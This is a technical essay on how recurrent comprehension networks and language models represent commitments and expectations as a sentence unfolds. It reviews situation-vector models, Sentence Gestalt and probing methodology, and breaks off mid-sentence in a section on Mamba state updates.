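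After "cola", the restaurant has a strongly positive score and the bar a negative one, although the utterance mentions neither. The waiter and the restaurant usually occur together because of a probabilistic constraint, but no hard rule requires a restaurant to exist whenever a waiter does. Nobody who enters the bar can call the waiter, but that does not make the restaurant an entailment, because a person in this world can call the waiter without entering any place. Elli also scores higher than Nancy after "cola", which Venhuizen and colleagues attribute to Elli's liking for cola.

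Sentences that begin with "someone" exclude surprisingly little. "Elli called the waiter" would exclude both that Elli entered the bar and that she called the bartender. "Someone called the waiter" excludes neither, because the caller might be someone else. Even after "she ordered cola", Elli may have ordered water if "she" refers to Nancy.

### "A restaurant" and "the restaurant"

In affirmative sentences, the network treats the same things as entailed whether the article is "a" or "the". After both "Elli entered a restaurant" and "Elli entered the restaurant", it gives strongly positive scores to Elli's existence, the restaurant's existence and the event.

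The network's scores for "the restaurant" and "a restaurant" differ under negation. After "Elli didn't enter the restaurant", the network still gives the restaurant's existence a strongly positive score. After "Elli didn't enter a restaurant", that score is negative, but not close to -1. In both cases, the network gives Elli's existence a positive score and her entering the restaurant a negative one. Linguists call the existence of the restaurant a presupposition of "the restaurant", because it still follows when the sentence is negated.

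To see how the scores are calculated, suppose that Elli exists in all of ten situations, the restaurant exists in six, and she enters it in three of those six. "Elli didn't enter a restaurant" removes the three situations in which she enters. The restaurant exists in three of the remaining seven, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.43, which is a score of -0.29. The restaurant may still exist, because somebody else may have gone there. "Elli didn't enter the restaurant" also removes the four situations without a restaurant. The restaurant exists in all three remaining situations, so its existence scores +1.

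Venhuizen and colleagues report scores for the complete sentences, but an ideal output would differ between "the" and "a" as soon as the article appears. "Elli didn't enter the" can only continue with "bar" or "restaurant", and either ending presupposes that the place exists. The prefix therefore entails that there is a bar or a restaurant, and the noun specifies which, whereas "Elli didn't enter a" entails nothing about places.

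However, Venhuizen and colleagues built the presupposition into the training targets. They added the existence of the restaurant to the target for every negated sentence with "the restaurant" and left it out for "a restaurant". The network only had to learn to combine the article with a negation two words earlier.

### Why "didn't order" gives scores near zero

After "Will ordered", the network gives positive scores to all four things he might have ordered, and water scores higher than cola because Will prefers water. After "Will didn't order", the scores for the orders are all close to zero, and only the score for Will's existence remains clearly positive.

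Venhuizen and colleagues attribute the zeros to the constraint that nobody can order both drinks or both foods. At least two of the four possible orders are therefore false in every situation, so "Will didn't order" always has some true ending. The prefix rules out no situations, so no probability changes.

This argument is about the disjunction of the four negated meanings. But the training target leads to their average, as Venhuizen and colleagues themselves predict later in the paper, and the average is not the same in every situation. Let $n_i$ be the number of things that Will orders in situation $i$, which can be 0, 1 or 2. If we assume for now that Will exists in every situation, the ideal outputs are

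$$\text{Will ordered: } o_i = \frac{n_i}{4}, \qquad \text{Will didn't order: } o'_i = 1 - \frac{n_i}{4}$$

The disjunction is 1 everywhere, but the average is 1 where Will orders nothing, 0.75 where he orders one thing and 0.5 where he orders two, so it gives more weight to situations with fewer orders.

The two outputs add up to 1 in every situation. For any proposition $a$, it follows that

$$P(a) = P(o)\,P(a \mid o) + P(o')\,P(a \mid o')$$

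The prior is thus a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities. If "Will ordered" makes cola more likely, "Will didn't order" must make it less likely. With ideal outputs, the positive scores after one prefix and the zeros after the other can't both be right.

That changes if Will is missing from some situations. The target for a negated sentence includes the existence of the person named, so the ideal output after "Will didn't order" is 0 for situations in which Will doesn't exist. This makes everything that involves Will more likely, including his orders. This increase can offset the negative effect of the averaging.

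To see how large the two effects might be, suppose that whenever Will exists, he is equally likely to order cola, water or no drink, and independently equally likely to order fries, salad or no food. Each of the four orders then has the same score:

| Ideal output | Will exists in every situation | Will exists in 87.5% of situations |
|---|---|---|
| "Will ordered", average | +0.125 | +0.18 |
| "Will didn't order", average | -0.125 | 0 |
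| "Will didn't order", disjunction | 0 | +0.06 |

I chose 87.5% because it makes the two effects cancel exactly. But Will must be missing from at least one of the 150 situations, because if he existed in all of them, his existence could only score 0, and Venhuizen and colleagues report a positive score from the network.

So a score of zero doesn't follow from the averaged target in general, and it follows from the disjunction only if Will always exists. A near-zero score is compatible with the way the network learned, but it would come from two effects that roughly cancel. Checking this would require knowing how often Will and his orders occur in the 150 situations. Either way, the four orders are open after "didn't order", since each of these vectors gives weight both to situations with a given order and to situations without it.

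### Who "he" is

After "Mike called the bartender", the pronoun "he" can refer to either man. Five of the ten possible endings are about Mike, who may pay or order one of four things. The other five are about the bartender, who may arrive or bring one of four things. The prefix entails that Mike called the bartender, and so rules out that Mike entered the restaurant or called the waiter.

At "he", the network gives moderately positive scores to both the bartender arriving and Mike paying. The arrival scores slightly higher, although both endings are equally frequent in the language. If Mike calls the bartender, the bartender arrives with probability 0.62 and Mike pays with probability 0.46. The ideal output gives more weight to an ending that is true in more situations, so the preference comes from how likely the events are in the world rather than how often the endings are mentioned.

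The next word shows who "he" is, the bartender if it is "arrived" and Mike if it is "paid". After "paid", the score for the bartender arriving stays slightly positive, which is correct because Mike's paying doesn't prevent the bartender from arriving. The network had no pronoun labels, but only servers can arrive and only customers can pay in this world, so each verb identifies the subject by itself. The network could get these two endings right without linking "he" to anybody.

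The surprisals are 0.44 for "arrived" and 0.66 for "paid". These correspond to probabilities of about 0.64 and 0.52 with natural logarithms, or 0.74 and 0.63 with base 2. Either way, they sum to more than 1, which would be impossible for the probabilities of two alternative next words. It is possible here because the numbers measure how well each completed meaning fits the previous output, and both meanings can be true in the same situation. A comprehension network's surprisal therefore can't be used as a substitute for a language model's.

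### Who "someone" is

After "Someone entered the bar", each of the four people has a score of about +0.5 for having entered. If only one person had entered and all four were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.25. That is close to the priors, which range from 0.23 to 0.29, so none of the scores would be clearly positive. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of more than 0.6, so the output represents an average of about two and a half people in the bar. The prefix entails only that at least one of them entered, but the scores are this high because people in this world tend to go to the same place.

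"He" raises the scores for Mike and Will, and "she" raises the scores for Elli and Nancy. With an ideal output, "she" would establish that at least one of the two women entered the bar, without determining which. Elli and Nancy have slightly higher priors than the men, so "she" is less surprising than "he" (0.92 against 1.12).

The readings for "Someone entered the bar she ordered" are harder to trust. Venhuizen and colleagues report that Nancy's scores favour cola over water and that this agrees with the constraints on the world. But in their list of constraints, Nancy prefers water and Elli prefers cola. They also used Elli's preference to explain why she scored higher than Nancy in the sentence about the waiter. Reducing the sample to 150 situations may have changed the preferences, or the labels or text may contain a mistake.

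The conflict also affects the comparison between "cola" and "water". After "cola", the scores lean slightly towards Nancy, and the entropy is 3.51, compared with 3.60 after "water". Venhuizen and colleagues interpret this as slightly less uncertainty about who "she" is. But the commitments don't depend on anybody's preferences, so after "cola" it is settled that at least one woman has entered the bar and ordered cola, but not which one.

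### Frank's networks and unseen sentences

The idea of training a recurrent network to output situations goes back to Stefan Frank and colleagues. Frank's *Sentence Comprehension as the Construction of a Situational Representation* used the world of Bob and Jilly and a language of 15 words and 328 sentences. An Elman network with only six hidden units learned from 290 of the sentences. Twenty-two of the other 38 were new descriptions of situations the network had seen during training. The remaining 16 described new situations, in which somebody played with the dog inside or played hide-and-seek outside.

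Frank measured success with a comprehension score, the predecessor of the inference score. A score of 1 means that the output supports the described situation as strongly as the correct vector does. The average scores over ten networks were 0.27 for the training sentences, 0.24 for new descriptions and 0.18 for new situations. Frank counted a sentence as misunderstood only if its score was negative, and none of the sentences about new situations were misunderstood by this criterion.

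However, when the two parts of these same sentences are scored separately, the first part has a negative score in 20.6% of cases. A network could make "Bob plays with the dog inside" more likely as a whole while making "Bob plays with the dog" less likely. A single score for the complete meaning can hide such errors, which is a good reason to score every proposition.

The target after every word probably also mattered. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of network received its target only after the last word. The learning rule changed the connections of a word only while that word was the input, so words that never end a sentence, such as "plays" and "is", kept their random initial weights. That network misunderstood the first part of almost 70% of the sentences about new situations. (Frank also trained the later networks for longer, so not all of the improvement need come from the additional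 targets.)

Frank and Haselager made the test harder by using a language with 20 words and 3,558 possible sentences, including some in which word order changes the meaning. They also left the recurrent connections at random values and trained only the layers that convert the network's state into a situation. The training data used "wins" but never "beats Bob" to describe Jilly winning, and again left out hide-and-seek being played outside and the dog being inside.

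| Test sentences | Score for the whole sentence | Score for the new element |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with new uses of "beats" or "loses to" | 0.28 | 0.30 (who won) |
| 14 with new combinations of game and place | 0.27 | 0.29 (game), 0.76 (place) |
| 100 random sentences, some seen in training | 0.60 | – |

None of the sentences in the first two groups had a negative overall score. This is evidence that Frank's networks generalise to unseen sentences, and the network of Venhuizen and colleagues provides no such evidence. But these sentences state outright who won or what somebody played, so an ideal network would score 1. A score of 0.28 means that the networks moved in the right direction but were far from treating what the sentences said as certain.

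*Sentence Comprehension as Mental Simulation* (Frank and Vigliocco, 2011) tracks how the scores for situations change with each word of a sentence. The paper uses a world with three people and 44 basic situations, and a language of 13,556 sentences. In "Heidi beats Charlie at soccer", the score for Heidi winning rises sharply at "beats", which establishes that she wins. "Charlie" slightly raises both the probability that he plays with the ball and the probability that he plays hide-and-seek, since he must be playing something. "Soccer" then further raises the probability that he plays with the ball and lowers the probability that he plays hide-and-seek, which is incompatible with soccer.

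This network's curves are harder to interpret because its output changes gradually, and the next word can arrive before the change is complete. The score for Heidi winning therefore keeps rising after "beats", partly because of a word the network has already read. In an ordinary Elman network, each word has its full effect in one step.

Frank and Vigliocco also calculated how much each word should tell an ideal reader about the sentence and about the situation. They did this with two versions of surprisal:

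| | Heidi | beats | Charlie | at | soccer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the word | 1.99 | 0.73 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Surprisal of the situation | 0 | 2.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.58 |

"At" is informative about the sentence, because another word could have appeared there, but it adds nothing about the situation. "Beats" is the most predictable word and changes the meaning the most. In the fully trained network, the surprisal of the situation and the corresponding reduction in entropy together explained 45.8% of the variance in how long the output took to settle after a word. The surprisal of the word explained another 0.2%. The output of this type of network therefore changes mainly with what a word adds about the situation.

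In *Expectation-based Comprehension*, Venhuizen, Crocker and Brouwer used this approach to separate knowledge of the world from experience with the language. Their world had 45 propositions about three people going out for the evening. They sampled 15,000 situations from it and reduced these to 150. By varying how common events were in the world and how common sentences were in training, they showed that both influence what the network expects next.

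### A state that answers questions

The Sentence Gestalt model, which goes back to work by St. John and McClelland around 1990, has two parts. The first reads the words and updates an internal state. The second takes this state and a question about the event, such as who the agent is, and outputs an answer. During training, the model has to answer such questions after every word. The state itself has no training target, so the model develops its own code for the information it needs to answer them.

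The questions can come after any word, so the answers show what is settled and what is only likely at that point. After "The man plays", the model correctly identifies the agent and the action. It hasn't yet read what he plays, so it spreads its answer over the possibilities, favouring chess over Monopoly if chess was more common in training.

Later simulations with the model also measured how much each word changes the state, by summing the absolute changes in all its units. They compared this sum with the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits its context poorly. The model reproduced the pattern of 16 known N400 findings. One is that an unexpected word causes a smaller response if its meaning is close to the expected word's. In the model, two endings that never occurred in training could cause changes of different sizes, depending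 on how many features they shared with the expected ending.

Like surprisal and entropy, the size of the change doesn't identify the propositions involved. A large change might reflect a new commitment, the loss of an old one or a shift between expectations. Researchers can distinguish these only through the questions, and only for the aspects of an event they ask about. Frank also objects that such a network learns only as much about the world as the questions require, for example that people eat soup with a spoon, whereas a situation vector connects each proposition with all the others.

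### Meanings without a network

Suurmeijer asked whether explicit rules could build the meanings that a recurrent network produces for partial sentences. In this rule-based system, a word or phrase stands for a set of proposition vectors, and rules from formal semantics combine the sets. Averaging the vectors in a set gives a single vector, which we can score like a network's output.

In "John entered the restaurant and ordered wine", the rules combine the two verb phrases before they add John. At that stage the meaning is roughly "someone entered the restaurant and ordered wine". "John entered the restaurant" already has a positive score and "John entered the bar" a negative one, but both are still open because the someone might be Ellen. Adding John turns the first into an entailment and the second into an exclusion. The steps follow the grammatical structure, so John comes last although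 his name is the first word, and the system therefore can't replace word-by-word readings. Suurmeijer also compares the system with the network only qualitatively, observing that the intermediate meanings in both lie between the possible complete ones.

The treatment of negation is useful, though, because it leads to the same problem as "didn't order". Suurmeijer negates every vector in the set and then averages, so a phrase and its negation add up to 1 in every situation. The two can still be very similar, with a cosine of 0.90 between "order" and "not order", compared with 0.31 for "pay" and "not pay". "Someone ordered something" and "there is something that someone didn't order" are usually both true, so an averaged negation of this kind rules out very little.

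In *Probabilities in language and the world*, Suurmeijer, Filip and Venhuizen applied the inference score to syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, if every singer plays the piano but some trumpet players don't, then some trumpet players aren't singers. They sampled 10,000 situations in which six individuals can each have three properties, and scored possible conclusions against both premises together. Valid conclusions were scored as entailments, and the other scores showed how likely the remaining conclusions were.

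These scores come directly from the situation vectors, so they confirm that the representation handles quantifiers such as "all" and "not all" but are not evidence about what a network can learn. The vectors alone also don't reproduce the mistakes people often make with syllogisms. Suurmeijer and colleagues propose to model these mistakes with a recurrent network that reads the argument word by word, and to vary how often each conclusion follows particular premises in training.

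### The meanings come with the training data

The main objection to using any of these networks as evidence about language models is that their training supplies the meanings. The target vector for "Mike ordered cola" is 0 in every situation where he orders water, so the network doesn't have to derive the fact that one drink excludes the other.

The objection also applies to the readings in the middle of a sentence, although these are supplied less directly. Minimising the squared error leads any system to the average of the possible meanings. A lookup table that stored this average for every prefix of the 278 utterances would show the same commitments, ambiguous "he" and undecided "someone". The network does show that a state of 120 numbers, updated one word at a time, can carry enough information to do nearly as well as the table. Frank and Haselager's results suggest that the recurrent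 part doesn't even need training for this, as long as the layers that read it are trained on meanings.

A lookup table would have no entry for a new sentence, so the tests on unseen sentences show that the network does more than retrieve stored answers. But they show only that a network can extend a mapping from words to situations after seeing thousands of examples, not that it could find the mapping without any.

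Giving the networks meanings during training is defensible if they are models of human comprehension, because people don't learn what words mean from text alone. The situation vectors stand in for people's experience of the world. Venhuizen and colleagues suggest deriving the situations from data, such as many people's written descriptions of everyday activities. That would make the simulated world more realistic, but the network would still receive the meanings separately from the words.

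A recurrent language model trained on the same 278 utterances would need to retain different information from a network trained to output meanings. "Elli entered a restaurant" and "Elli entered the restaurant" mean the same in this world, but only the second can continue with "she ordered cola", so a language model would need to retain the article. "Elli didn't enter a restaurant" and "Elli didn't enter the restaurant" differ in whether they entail that a restaurant exists, but both utterances end at "restaurant", so a language model could discard the difference after that word without making its predictions worse.

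## Training probes on hidden states

We need a probe to find out whether a recurrent language model still distinguishes "a restaurant" from "the restaurant" after reading "Elli entered a restaurant", or whether it treats a given proposition as entailed. The probe learns to predict from the frozen model's hidden state after each word whether a proposition is entailed, excluded or open. We then test the probe on sentences, and if possible propositions, that it was not trained on.

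For a single proposition, the simplest probe computes a score for each of the three labels, $s = Vh_t + b$, and picks the label with the highest score. If the state $h_t$ has 650 numbers, $V$ has 1,950 weights.

Choosing test sentences for recurrent networks takes particular care, because two sentences that begin with the same words produce the same hidden states until they diverge. If "No dog barked" is in the training set and "No dog slept" is in the test set, two of the three test states are already in the training data, along with their labels. The test should therefore count only states whose prefixes don't occur in the training sentences.

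### Most labels are open

Take a language with eight sentences, each made of "no" or "some", "dog" or "fox", and "barked" or "slept". Puppies are dogs, dogs and foxes are the only animals, and otherwise anything can happen. The labels for five propositions are:

| Proposition | No | No dog | No dog barked | Some dog barked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog barked | open | open | excluded | entailed |
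| A puppy barked | open | open | excluded | open |
| An animal barked | open | open | open | entailed |
| A dog slept | open | open | open | open |
| A fox barked | open | open | open | open |

No proposition in the table is settled before the verb. "No dog" already entails that dogs didn't both bark and sleep, but a probe can find this only if someone includes that proposition. The last two columns show how "no" reverses the direction of inference. "Some dog barked" settles the more general claim about animals, while "No dog barked" settles the more specific one about puppies.

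There is evidence that recurrent language models register this reversal. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on LSTMs that had learned next-word prediction from Wikipedia. The probes distinguished contexts that allow inferences from general to specific, such as those created by "no", from closely matched contexts that allow the opposite, such as those created by "some". The examples were split evenly between the two kinds, and the probes classified 97% correctly. When the probe's training data left out one of nine constructions, accuracy on that construction ranged from 66% for superlatives to 97% for "no" against "some". But a direction of inference is not a proposition, so a state can mark that "no" has occurred without excluding that a puppy barked. Jumelet and colleagues also leave open whether the networks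 learn the inferences or some other property that these contexts share.

The labels in our small language are very unbalanced, unlike those in their data. Of the 120 labels across all eight sentences, 5 are "entailed", 4 are "excluded" and 111 are "open". A probe that always outputs "open" is right 92.5% of the time but never detects a commitment. It is still right 77.5% of the time when we count only the labels assigned after the third word.

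Suppose another probe gets 90% of the labels of each kind right. Its overall accuracy is then 90%, which is lower than the useless probe's. Averaging the accuracy over the three labels ranks the two probes correctly, since the useless probe then gets only 33%, but the better probe's 90% average overstates how reliable its reported commitments are. In a test set ten times as large, this probe would find 81 of the 90 commitments but also mistake 111 open propositions for commitments, so only 42% of the commitments it reports would be real.

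A better measure combines recall, the share of real commitments that the probe finds, with precision, the share of reported commitments that are real:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The useless probe scores 0 and the other scores 0.57. One should calculate this score separately for entailed and excluded propositions, and separately after each word, because a probe might do well overall by recognising the end of a sentence. One can also check the timing by counting how often the probe's reading changes from "open" to the correct label at exactly the right word.

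The problem also arises outside toy languages. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* describes two sets of probes for the contents of boxes, trained on activations from the transformer CodeLlama-13B. One set used activations from the phrases that moved objects around, and the other used those from the end of the final question. Their accuracies on the objects mentioned in the text were 88% and 89%. But the probes on the earlier phrases found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, with a precision of 13%, while the probes at the end of the question found 63%, with a precision of 57%. Accuracy alone would suggest that the model represented the contents about equally well at both points.

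Training also needs to account for the imbalance. The researchers weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency when training these probes, so that "not present" couldn't dominate. This weighting tends to make a probe predict rare labels more often, which can raise recall but lower precision. The test data should keep their natural proportions.

### One probe per proposition or one for all

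The box study trained a separate probe for each of 100 objects. With separate probes, a good result for "A dog barked" shows that this proposition can be read from the state, but it does not show whether propositions without their own probes can be.

The alternative is a single probe that takes both the state and an encoding of the proposition as input. For each label $\ell$, it can compute

$$s_\ell(p, h_t) = e_p^\top W_\ell\, h_t + b_\ell$$

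where $e_p$ is a vector for the proposition and $W_\ell$ is a learned matrix. For any one proposition, $e_p^\top W_\ell$ is simply a row of weights, so the probe is still linear in the state. But the same matrices serve every proposition, and we can therefore test the probe on propositions that it never saw in training. Success there would suggest that the network stores different propositions in a systematic way.

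A shared probe isn't necessarily simpler than separate ones. With states and proposition vectors of 650 numbers each, it has about 1.27 million weights, compared with about 100,000 for 51 separate probes. It can also learn to match words, because if $e_p$ comes from running "A dog barked" through the same network, it may resemble the state after "Some dog barked" just because the wording is similar. The test should therefore also pair "Some dog barked" with propositions like "No dog barked", where the words match but the proposition is false, and "A puppy barked", where the word "puppy" isn't in the sentence.

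The way propositions are encoded affects how well a probe performs. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments with BART, a transformer, the probe recovered the complete contents of 75.0% of beakers when BART itself encoded an English description of each proposition. It recovered 45.7% when the encoding came from hand-designed features passed through a small trained network. A shared probe may therefore fail because the propositions are poorly encoded rather than because the state lacks the information.

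Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, use a different method to avoid a separate classifier for every complete proposition. Their probes read word-level information such as "Greg" and "nurse" from a transformer's activations at individual tokens and bind it into propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), which allows new combinations of known parts. A recurrent network has no separate activations to return to for each earlier word, so the names, the jobs and the links between them would all have to come from the current state.

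### One probe for all positions or one per position

A network may change how it stores a piece of information without losing it. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) found this in an LSTM language model that had to choose between singular and plural verbs. In their test sentences, five words separated the subject from the verb, including one noun that differed from the subject in number.

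A single probe for all positions decoded the subject's number well around the subject and the verb but less well in between. Yet the model usually produced the right verb form, so the information must have survived. Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each position and tested every probe at every position. Probes trained at the subject did poorly elsewhere, while those trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked about equally well on one another's positions. The LSTM apparently stored the number in one form when it processed the subject and in another form afterwards.

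If a probe shared across word positions fails, the network may still have the information. If it succeeds, the commitment remains readable in the same form from word to word, which is a stronger result than success with a separate probe for each position. Separate probes can find information whose form changes between positions, but each has less training data and can rely on whatever is typical of its position. It also helps to align sentences by their structure, as Giulianelli and colleagues did by counting from the subject, because the fourth word may be the verb in one sentence and part of the subject's description in another.

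An LSTM passes on both a memory cell and its gated output, so researchers must also choose which one to probe. For grammatical number, the choice made little difference. When the model went on to choose the right verb, average accuracy in the upper layer was 0.91 for the memory cell and 0.90 for the gated output. In the lower layer, the accuracies were only 0.76 and 0.74.

### Linear or non-linear probes

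Researchers often prefer linear probes because a powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. Hupkes and colleagues add that a linear layer usually turns the hidden state into the network's output, so a linear probe should be able to recover the information the output needs.

However, even a linear probe can perform simple inferences. Suppose the state stores only which words have occurred. To exclude "A dog barked", the probe could add up the evidence for "no", "dog" and "barked" and set a threshold that only all three together can reach. Excluding water is even easier, because the probe only has to detect "cola". A linear probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the network has excluded water or merely stored the word "cola".

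A better test uses labels that no weighted sum of separately stored words can produce:

| Sentence | A dog barked |
|---|---|
| It is true that some dog barked | entailed |
| It is true that no dog barked | excluded |
| It is false that some dog barked | excluded |
| It is false that no dog barked | entailed |

If the state records "true" or "false" as one number and "some" or "no" as another, a linear probe can get at most three of the four sentences right. It can get all four right only if the network has already combined the two words in its state. That combination could still be an accident, because even an untrained recurrent network mixes its inputs non-linearly. The same probe must therefore also be run on an untrained network.

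A non-linear probe could learn all four cases from the separate words, so its success is weaker evidence about the network. But a linear probe can miss information that the hidden state contains. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. These were not language models or comprehension networks, but they show what a gated state can do. The GRUs with 1,024 units stored each position in its own set of directions, and replacing what those directions held changed the repeated symbol as intended 100% of the time. With 48 units, the same method never worked, although the network repeated 95% of sequences correctly. The small GRUs instead stored the symbols at different magnitudes, with those at later positions scaled down further. An edit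 based on these magnitudes succeeded 83% of the time.

Li and colleagues also found that a powerful read-out recovered far more than a simple one. On the beaker task, a linear probe on BART recovered 7.55% of complete states, whereas a full BART decoder, trained to write out the state, recovered 53.5%. The decoder recovered none from a randomly initialised model, so its success depended on what BART had learned, but this result doesn't show how much of the reasoning took place in the decoder.

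### Labels from logic or from probabilities

The labels in the table for "No dog barked" come from logic, which requires a complete list of possible sentences and situations. Ordinary text has no such list, so one might instead label each prefix with the probability that the proposition is true, estimated from the ways the text continues. The probe then predicts a number rather than one of three classes.

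Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, used targets of this kind for artificial symbol sequences. In the simplest case, a process with three hidden states generates the symbols, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hidden state after any prefix. Riechers et al. trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from the activations to these probabilities. The fit was close for the trained networks and poor for untrained ones. For the LSTMs, the map also preserved the similarities between pairs of prefixes, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00 on three processes.

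This is good evidence that next-word training can produce a state that represents uncertainty about something the network never observes. But the networks in these experiments need the probabilities to predict well, because those probabilities determine everything about later symbols. A network may not need to represent whether Mike has paid, since that may make no difference to any later word.

Probability labels also do a poor job of separating a commitment from a strong expectation. If 99% of the sentences that begin "Mike entered the" end with "bar", the probability label for the bar is 0.99, while the logical label is "open". A probe that outputs 1 instead of 0.99 has a squared error of only 0.0001, so training barely penalizes it for treating the bar as certain. Logical labels make the distinction, but they may be an unfair test of the network. If "restaurant" is possible but never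 occurs in the training text, nothing in that text shows that the proposition is open.

In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, based on text adventures, the game engine supplies the facts but not which of them a reader could know at a given point. They therefore trained another BART model to predict the facts from the transcript, and labelled a proposition "unknown" when this model wasn't confident enough. A "true" label then means that the proposition is predictable from similar games, even if the text doesn't entail it. For example, if refrigerators are nearly always in kitchens in these games, "The refrigerator is in the kitchen" can be labelled true before the player has seen either.

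Labels from any source have to describe the prefix. Giulianelli and colleagues labelled the state after every word with the grammatical number of the sentence's main verb, even for words before the subject. That works for studying how the number is stored, but no reader could know the number after only "The", so a probe for commitments needs the label "open" there.

### Arithmetic as the model case

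The experiment by Hupkes and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties because every prefix of an arithmetic expression has exact intermediate values. Their networks read whole numbers from -10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets, each as a separate word. An expression with nine numbers has 33 words. The networks were trained on 3,000 expressions of each length (one, two, four, five and seven numbers), and the only target was the value of the complete expression. These were comprehension networks, but unlike those of Venhuizen and colleagues, they received no targets mid-sentence.

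Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 GRUs, all with 15 hidden units. Three of the simple networks failed to learn the structure, and it was unclear how much the others had learned. Most of the GRUs generalised well, including to lengths missing from training, although their errors grew with length.

The best GRU's activations didn't show clearly how it did this. Two of its 15 units changed sharply whenever the next number had to be subtracted rather than added, but one of the two had almost no influence on the output. Looking at single units also misses any information the network spreads across several of them. Hupkes and colleagues therefore wrote down what the state should contain after every word if the network follows the recursive procedure, which finishes each bracket separately, and if it follows the cumulative one, which keeps a running total.

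To keep a running total, the network has to keep track of whether to add or subtract the next number. In both 8 - ((5 - 7) - 2) and 8 + ((5 - 7) - 2), a minus sign precedes the final 2, but the network has to add the 2 in the first expression, where the total goes from 10 to 12, and subtract it in the second, where the total goes from 6 to 4. Under the cumulative hypothesis, the state should therefore also contain whether to add or subtract, and Hupkes and colleagues trained a probe for this too.

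| Probe | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | correlation, nine numbers | 0.95 |
| Result within the current bracket | correlation, nine numbers | 0.52 |
| Add or subtract | accuracy, up to five numbers | 0.98–1.00 |
| Add or subtract | accuracy, nine numbers | 0.93 |

The recursive and running-total hypotheses predict the same value at some points, such as after the first number and at the end. A network that only kept a running total would therefore partly match the recursive values, so the correlation of 0.52 doesn't mean that the network was half recursive.

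The cumulative hypothesis doesn't fit perfectly either. It predicts that the total stays constant while the network reads brackets and operators, but the probe's readings changed smoothly at every word. The fit was also poor for expressions that branch to the right, like (5 - (2 - (3 - 7))). Their brackets all close at the end, so the network never has to recover an earlier operator, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why these expressions would be hard. Yet the GRU's own answers were also much worse on them. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network only roughly follows the cumulative procedure.

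This is an ideal case for word-by-word probing because the two hypotheses predict the same final answer but different intermediate states. Both are tested on the same network with the same type of probe, so the probe's power can't easily explain why one fits so much better. Each probe for a numerical value has only 15 weights and a constant, and the network was never trained to output the intermediate values.

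A similar test could use sentences such as "It is false that no dog barked". A network might cancel the two negations as soon as it reads "no", or it might first work out the meaning of "no dog barked" and then negate it. Either way, it ends up treating "A dog barked" as entailed, but the two procedures predict different hidden states after "no".

The arithmetic values are not quite commitments, though, because the running total is the value the expression would have if all its brackets closed immediately. After "5 - ((2 - 3", the total is 6, but the final value could still be almost anything. A comparable value for a sentence would be its meaning if it stopped there, which is different from what all its possible continuations have in common.

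### Truth values in a changing story

Li and colleagues probed directly for whether a proposition is true, false or unknown at a given point in a text. They use the term "information state" for the set of all situations compatible with the text so far.

Li and colleagues probed BART and T5, which are both transformers, so the results don't carry over directly to recurrent models. Before probing, they trained the networks further on two kinds of text. The Alchemy texts describe the contents of seven beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Each text fully determines what the beakers contain, so no proposition is unknown. The TextWorld transcripts come from text adventures in which the player may not have seen every room, and the transcripts used for testing came from nine game worlds not used for training.

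The following results come from linear probes for Alchemy and bilinear probes for TextWorld, like the shared probe described above. An entity, which can be a single object or a pair, counts as correct only if all the propositions about it are correct. A state counts as correct only if everything in it is correct.

| Read-out (% correct) | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, states |
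|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained transformer | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Always choose the most frequent state | 32.4 | 0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The TextWorld columns again show that common labels can be misleading. Choosing the most frequent state for each entity, without reading the text, gets 81.8% of entities right but only 1.8% of complete states. For Alchemy, scoring complete states adds less information. If each of seven beakers is right 75.5% of the time and the errors are independent, all seven will be right 14% of the time, almost exactly the figure for T5.

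The results are more informative when beakers that changed are separated from those that didn't. The text states the initial contents, which are still correct at the end for 62.7% of beakers. BART's probe had an error rate of 13.3% on these and 44.6% on the beakers that had changed. Assuming that nothing had happened would give the wrong answer for every changed beaker, so the probe's accuracy of about 55% on them is much better evidence that the activations reflect the effects of the instructions than its overall accuracy of 75%. The share of beakers the probe got wrong rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four.

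These readings describe the situation after whole sentences, not after each word. Li and colleagues ran the complete text through the encoder and, for Alchemy, read each beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that introduced it. This works because each word's activations in the BART and T5 encoders depend on later words as well as earlier ones. In a recurrent language model, the state after "the first beaker has two green" is the same whatever happens to the beaker later, so a probe would have to read its new contents from the states that come after the instructions.

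## Where the state lies in recent recurrent language models

A probe on an LSTM can read the memory cell or its gated output, and for grammatical number the choice hardly matters. Mamba, RWKV and gated linear-attention models have many more places to probe, because each layer carries its own matrices of numbers from word to word. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) probed a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Its 24 layers together carry more than half a million numbers, while the vector it computes at the current word has only 768. Researchers who probe transformers usually read that vector, but Mamba does not pass it on to the next word.

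### How a fact gets into the state and out again

A layer of Mamba-2 has several heads, each with its own matrix $H_t$. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give an update that we can write for one head as

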